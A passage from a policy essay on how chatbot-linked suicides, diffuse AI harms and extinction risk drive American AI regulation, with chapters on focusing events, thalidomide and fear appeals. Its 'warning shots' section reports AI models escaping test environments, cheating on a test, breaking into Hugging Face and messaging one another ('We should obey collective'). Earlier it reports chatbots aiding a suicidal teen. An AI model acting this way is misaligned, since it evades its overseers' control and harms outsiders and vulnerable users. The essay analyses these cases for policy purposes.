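These cases can't show whether chatbots raise the suicide rate. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 14,000 of 100 million chatbot users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. Chatbots may also prevent some suicides by directing people to a crisis line, and nobody could identify the people they saved. But officials can recognise a defect, such as a chatbot offering to help a 16-year-old write a suicide note, without knowing how many deaths it has caused, as they can with a faulty airbag.

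State legislators reacted quickly. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) counts five states that passed chatbot laws in 2025, and its *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 bills in 37 states the following year. By September 2026, twelve states had laws on "companion" chatbots, which hold continuing, humanlike conversations. All twelve require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI, and to detect signs of suicidal thinking and refer the user to help, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Ten add protections for minors. Nine of the twelve take effect only in 2027.

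The laws are narrower than their number suggests. NPR found that technology companies had helped draft many of the bills, and that some of those enacted in 2026 will exempt most of the popular chatbots. Such an exemption could leave out the kind of general-purpose product Raine used. In Congress, the House passed a children's online safety package in June, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). A Senate committee later advanced rival proposals that cover chatbots, and several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

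On October 14, 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. Florida had sued in June. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports the states' argument that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. OpenAI answered that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect.

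The states suing OpenAI are using consumer protection laws, which generally require them to show that a company deceived people or treated them unfairly. They don't have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. This approach has already worked against Meta, which agreed in August to an $18 billion settlement of claims that its social media had harmed children (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

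### Errors, bias and dependence

Most harm from chatbots probably never reaches a court. Suppose people ask them 100 million health questions a week and one answer in a million leads to a serious injury. That would be 5,200 injuries a year, but each doctor would see one patient, who might not mention the chatbot.

Bias is even harder to notice. If a hiring program ranks women slightly below equally qualified men, thousands may miss out on jobs without any of them having evidence of bias, because the pattern appears only when someone compares many decisions. Someone who slowly comes to depend on a chatbot for company or judgement can't say when the harm happened.

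Rules on these harms have advanced more slowly in the United States. Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems in 2024 and postponed it the next year. MultiState's *State AI Chatbot Regulation Tackles Disclosure and Safety in 2026* (2026) describes states shifting from broad frameworks to targeted subjects such as child safety. *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, from the consumer group Public Citizen, separates bills against "extreme harms" to minors from bills against manipulative features. California enacted a bill against extreme harms in 2025, and its governor vetoed one against manipulative features. The vetoed bill was also stricter in other ways, so the comparison only suggests that bills against extreme harms become law more easily.

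Concern about suicides has nevertheless produced some protection against diffuse harms. Most of the companion chatbot laws require companies to take reasonable steps against emotional dependence in minors, and the suits against OpenAI cover bad medical advice to adults. Lawmakers also sometimes act without a tragedy. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 set rules for systems that rank job applicants or assess borrowers, although no single accident had made those systems notorious.

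### Human extinction

Some researchers warn that AI systems more capable than people could escape human control and kill everyone, or permanently take power from humanity. This danger would be near the extreme of both of Slovic's dimensions, dread and unknown risk. But it has no past case to recall and no victims to name. Films supply plenty of images, though they may also make the danger seem like fiction.

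In September 2026, 73% of Americans polled said they were concerned about AI as a threat to human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But few treat the threat as urgent. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Some may not really believe that extinction is likely, and others may think that nobody can do anything about it.

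The most drastic proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty", according to Sanders's office (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

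Part of the definition in Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covers any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Read literally, that might include models already on sale. The bill has not become law, and it goes further than most voters seem to want. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans would rather slow AI development than stop it.

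Less sweeping proposals may be more likely to succeed. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. The bill would also override state AI laws, so unless Congress made an exception, a law about future catastrophes could cancel rules that states passed after real deaths.

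| | Suicides after chatbot use | Errors, bias and dependence | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | Named | Mostly unaware of the cause | None so far |
| Who is responsible | One company in each case | Many companies and users | Whoever builds the system |
| Past cases | Dozens of alleged cases | Probably very many, few of them traced | None |
| American response by late 2026 | Twelve state laws on companion chatbots and suits by nine states | A few broad laws and parts of the chatbot laws | Mostly proposals, including a federal ban |

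The amount of regulation roughly follows how easily people can identify a victim and a culprit. It doesn't follow the possible number of victims.

### Focusing events

In political science, a *focusing event* is a sudden, rare and harmful event that draws the attention of the public and officials at the same time. Thomas Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster*. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), he found that most such events change which issues dominate the political agenda, and that interest groups then try to expand or contain the issue.

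Getting a problem onto the agenda doesn't guarantee that policy will change. John Kingdon, whose work Birkland built on, argued that policy changes when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political mood briefly coincide. This may help explain why earthquakes have changed American policy more than hurricanes. In lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, Birkland could name only one hurricane, Andrew in 1992, that had influenced state policy as much as the disasters he had just shown. After earthquakes, engineers and seismologists had stricter building codes ready to propose, but no comparable group of experts pressed for change after hurricanes.

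### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

American drug regulation shows how a disaster can help a proposal that has already been prepared. In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry, mainly because he thought its prices were too high. His 1961 bill would have made companies license patented drugs to competitors after three years. It would also have made them prove that new drugs worked, whereas the existing law, from 1938, required evidence only of safety. By June 1962, opponents in the Senate had removed much of the bill.

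A West German company began selling the sedative thalidomide in 1957. Many pregnant women took it for morning sickness, and about 10,000 children worldwide were born with severe defects, often with very short or missing limbs. In 1960, an American company applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell the drug. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application, kept asking for better evidence of safety until the German company withdrew the drug in November 1961.

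On July 15, 1962, the *Washington Post* put Kelsey's story on its front page. Kefauver's staff had given the reporter the lead. Within three months, both houses of Congress unanimously passed a stronger bill. The bill required companies to show in well-controlled studies that a drug worked, and to wait for the FDA's approval before selling it. Previously, they could start selling if the agency did not object in time.

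The new law only partly matched the disaster. Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the market under the old law. But the American company had given the drug to about 20,000 patients in loosely supervised trials, and Congress tightened the rules for such trials. The new requirement to prove effectiveness had little to do with thalidomide, which did work as a sedative. It addressed the diffuse, routine harm of people taking medicines that did nothing. When the FDA reviewed 3,443 older products, it found 1,051 ineffective. Kefauver's patent proposal did not become law.

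Advocates of AI safety hope to repeat this, but the law also had drawbacks. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that it had more than halved the number of new drugs and harmed patients on balance. Critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and that many of the missing drugs would have been of little use.

A ready proposal and a terrible event are not always enough to win new rules, either. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at a school in Connecticut. Four months later, a bill for wider background checks on gun buyers failed in the Senate, although most Americans supported it. Gun owners were well organised, whereas nobody wanted to defend thalidomide. AI companies are rich and have many satisfied users, so AI's political support is somewhere between that of guns and thalidomide.

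### Warning shots

In AI safety, a *warning shot* is an incident that does limited harm but shows that AI could do far greater harm, early enough for people to prevent it. Such incidents have high signal value but can still pass unnoticed, as the stuck valve at the Davis-Besse reactor did before the Three Mile Island accident.

Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* lists several AI warning shots that officials largely ignored. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its Claude model to do 80–90% of the work in several successful attacks. Over the next few months, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model had escaped a test environment and posted on public web pages without being told to.

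The incident that did attract attention came in July, when two OpenAI models being tested on their hacking ability got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said the models were trying to cheat on the test. The company had loosened their safeguards for the test, according to *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026).

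Members of Congress responded within days. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require the largest companies to report safety incidents and build a way to shut down their systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that six House members proposed independent security audits. Fifteen Republican state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve its data. When Sanders and Casar announced their ban, they quoted messages between OpenAI's agents, including "We should obey collective".

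Severity cannot explain why this incident stood out, since the theft in Mexico hurt far more people. Digital Spirits suggests that it stood out because it made a good story and OpenAI itself announced it as important, while the details of the Mythos escape were deep in a 244-page document. This explanation is plausible but rests on one success and a few failures. The OpenAI models had also found a previously unknown software vulnerability, which made the incident more technically significant.

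So far the July incident fits Birkland's findings on agendas better than it fits the thalidomide case. It produced letters and bills, but in September NPR reported that there were still no federal laws governing AI systems or the companies that develop them. Officials had also acted against powerful models before the incident. In June the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models, and California had passed a law in 2025 requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

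Publicising an incident that has already happened is easier to defend than waiting for one, because people who wait accept whatever harm occurs in the meantime, however large. If the first AI system able to kill everyone tried to do so, there might be no smaller failure beforehand to prompt new rules, and legislators might not survive to pass any.

### Whether alarm changes opinions

A small study at Harvard in March 2026 measured the effect of hearing the case for extinction risk. The speaker was Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before and after the event, the audience estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9% (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public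 Event*).

Most people did not change their estimate, but 29 raised it and six lowered it. The average estimate among the 15 who had known a little about the subject rose by 12 points. None of the 10 self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

This is weak evidence that alarm can change public opinion. There was no control group, and the speaker and the moderator wrote the study. The second survey came straight after the event, so it can't show whether the change lasted. The people who came were also already worried. For comparison, AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%.

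*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its present harms or benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines about a threat to humanity raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

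The experiments also tested the common complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms such as bias and misinformation. In one experiment, the extinction headlines lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but in the next they had no clear effect. People rated present harms as more likely than extinction whatever they had read. Talk of extinction therefore does not seem to make people overlook present harms. It could still leave legislatures less time to deal with them, which the experiments did not measure.

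Advocates might not need to make people more afraid of AI. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose repeatedly between two imaginary sets of AI rules. People picked rules that put safety first roughly 56% of the time and rules that put innovation first 44% of the time. Those who thought AI riskier preferred safety more strongly. This does not prove that frightening people would change their choices, because people who already favour caution may also be more inclined to see risk.

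Support for regulation is already broad, so the harder task is to make people care enough for legislators to notice. Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* argues that messages about extinction have failed to produce lasting public pressure, and that harms closer to people's lives raise more concern. Campaigners have begun to combine the two. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages to groups of liberals and conservatives, who recorded their reactions as they listened. The most persuasive sequence began with present problems such as harm to children, followed by the Hugging Face incident and then catastrophe, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). Such tests can't show whether the messages will change how people vote.

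Alarm about AI ending humanity could also divide the parties. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of liberals worried about this rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives stayed at about 45%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October are Republicans. Child safety rules may therefore win support that a superintelligence ban cannot.

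### Rules made for the last incident

Legislators who react to one event may prevent a repeat but neglect a greater danger. After September 11, the federal government concentrated on terrorism and let its ability to handle natural disasters decline. Birkland and a co-author found that this contributed to the failures after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, according to Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland*. In a letter to OpenAI about Hugging Face, posted on his office's website, Greg Casar and other members of Congress asked for rules "to prevent an incident like this one".

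Kate Klonick, a law professor, thinks the drama of the Hugging Face incident has already led Congress towards the wrong remedy, a kill switch, which is meant for a machine too powerful to control. In her view, the problem was that a company had turned off safeguards and built a poor test environment. She would require incident reports, independent audits, security standards for testing and liability for harm to outsiders. A bad choice could last, since governments find it hard to replace a regulatory system once companies have adapted to it.

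Her criticism of the kill switch is stronger than her explanation of the incident. OpenAI's precautions were inadequate, but the models also found a previously unknown flaw, so staff carelessness was only part of the cause. The same incident also led to a bill for independent audits, one of the remedies she recommends. After a focusing event, legislators' choice of rule depends partly on what someone has already drafted, as it did with thalidomide.

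The best rules to prepare are those that the incident justifies and that would also reveal other harms. After a suicide linked to a chatbot, for example, a state could require companies to let independent researchers study samples of conversations, with users' names removed. The researchers could look for dangerous replies to suicidal teenagers and count medical errors, which lawsuits are unlikely to uncover.

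### Losing credibility

People may stop listening to campaigners who describe every incident as the start of a catastrophe. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) warns against "moral panic" and argues that many chatbot bills copy measures that failed on social media, such as age checks and blanket bans. Ambrose writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that technology companies help fund, but it is fair to ask whether those measures work.

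Warnings about extinction attract extra suspicion because AI companies make them too. Klonick borrows the term "criti-hype" for criticizing an industry while accepting its boasts, which helps advertise its products. She thinks OpenAI's account of the July incident worked this way, because the company presented a failure of control as proof that its model was extraordinarily capable.

A warning can be reasonable even if nothing happens for years. If a disaster has a 10% chance of happening each year, there is a 59% chance of five years without one. *Big bang, low bar* argues that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. But an audience that heard "disaster is coming" instead of "10% a year" will feel misled after five years without a disaster. Advocates can protect their credibility by stating the probability and saying in advance what evidence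 would lower it.

### Fear and manipulation

Stirring up fear can be manipulative even when every statement is true. Suppose a campaigner wants a law against AI-designed viruses and opens each speech with a photograph of a teenager who died after using a chatbot. The death is real but isn't evidence about viruses, so the campaigner is relying on grief to win an argument that needs other support.

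The philosopher Robert Noggle argues that someone manipulates others by trying to make them believe, want or feel something that the manipulator thinks is inappropriate. By this account, frightening people about a real danger, in proportion to it, is a fair warning, no more manipulative than pointing out a fire. But it is hard to judge how much fear is proportionate. Because of probability neglect, a vivid story can cause much the same fear whether the danger is likely or remote, and even informed people disagree widely about the probability of extinction from AI.

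A campaigner can ask whether her appeal would still work if the audience knew why she had chosen it. People might feel manipulated if they learned that a speech about catastrophe began with harm to children because focus groups had responded well to that order. They would have less reason to object if the speaker explained how the two dangers were connected and how common each was. Explaining this may weaken the appeal, since adding statistics to Rokia's story reduced donations in the original experiment.

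The families' wishes matter too. Cynthia Montoya approached Colorado legislators herself because she wanted chatbots to be safer for minors, but by doing so she did not give other campaigners permission to use her daughter's death to promote a ban on superintelligence.

When robotaxi companies and their trade association ask for lighter or more uniform rules, they cite a routine harm instead, the tens of thousands of deaths on American roads each year. The figure is accurate, but such rules could prevent only a small share of those deaths soon, because driverless fleets still replace so little human driving. A company that cites road deaths against a rule should also estimate how many of them the rule would cause.
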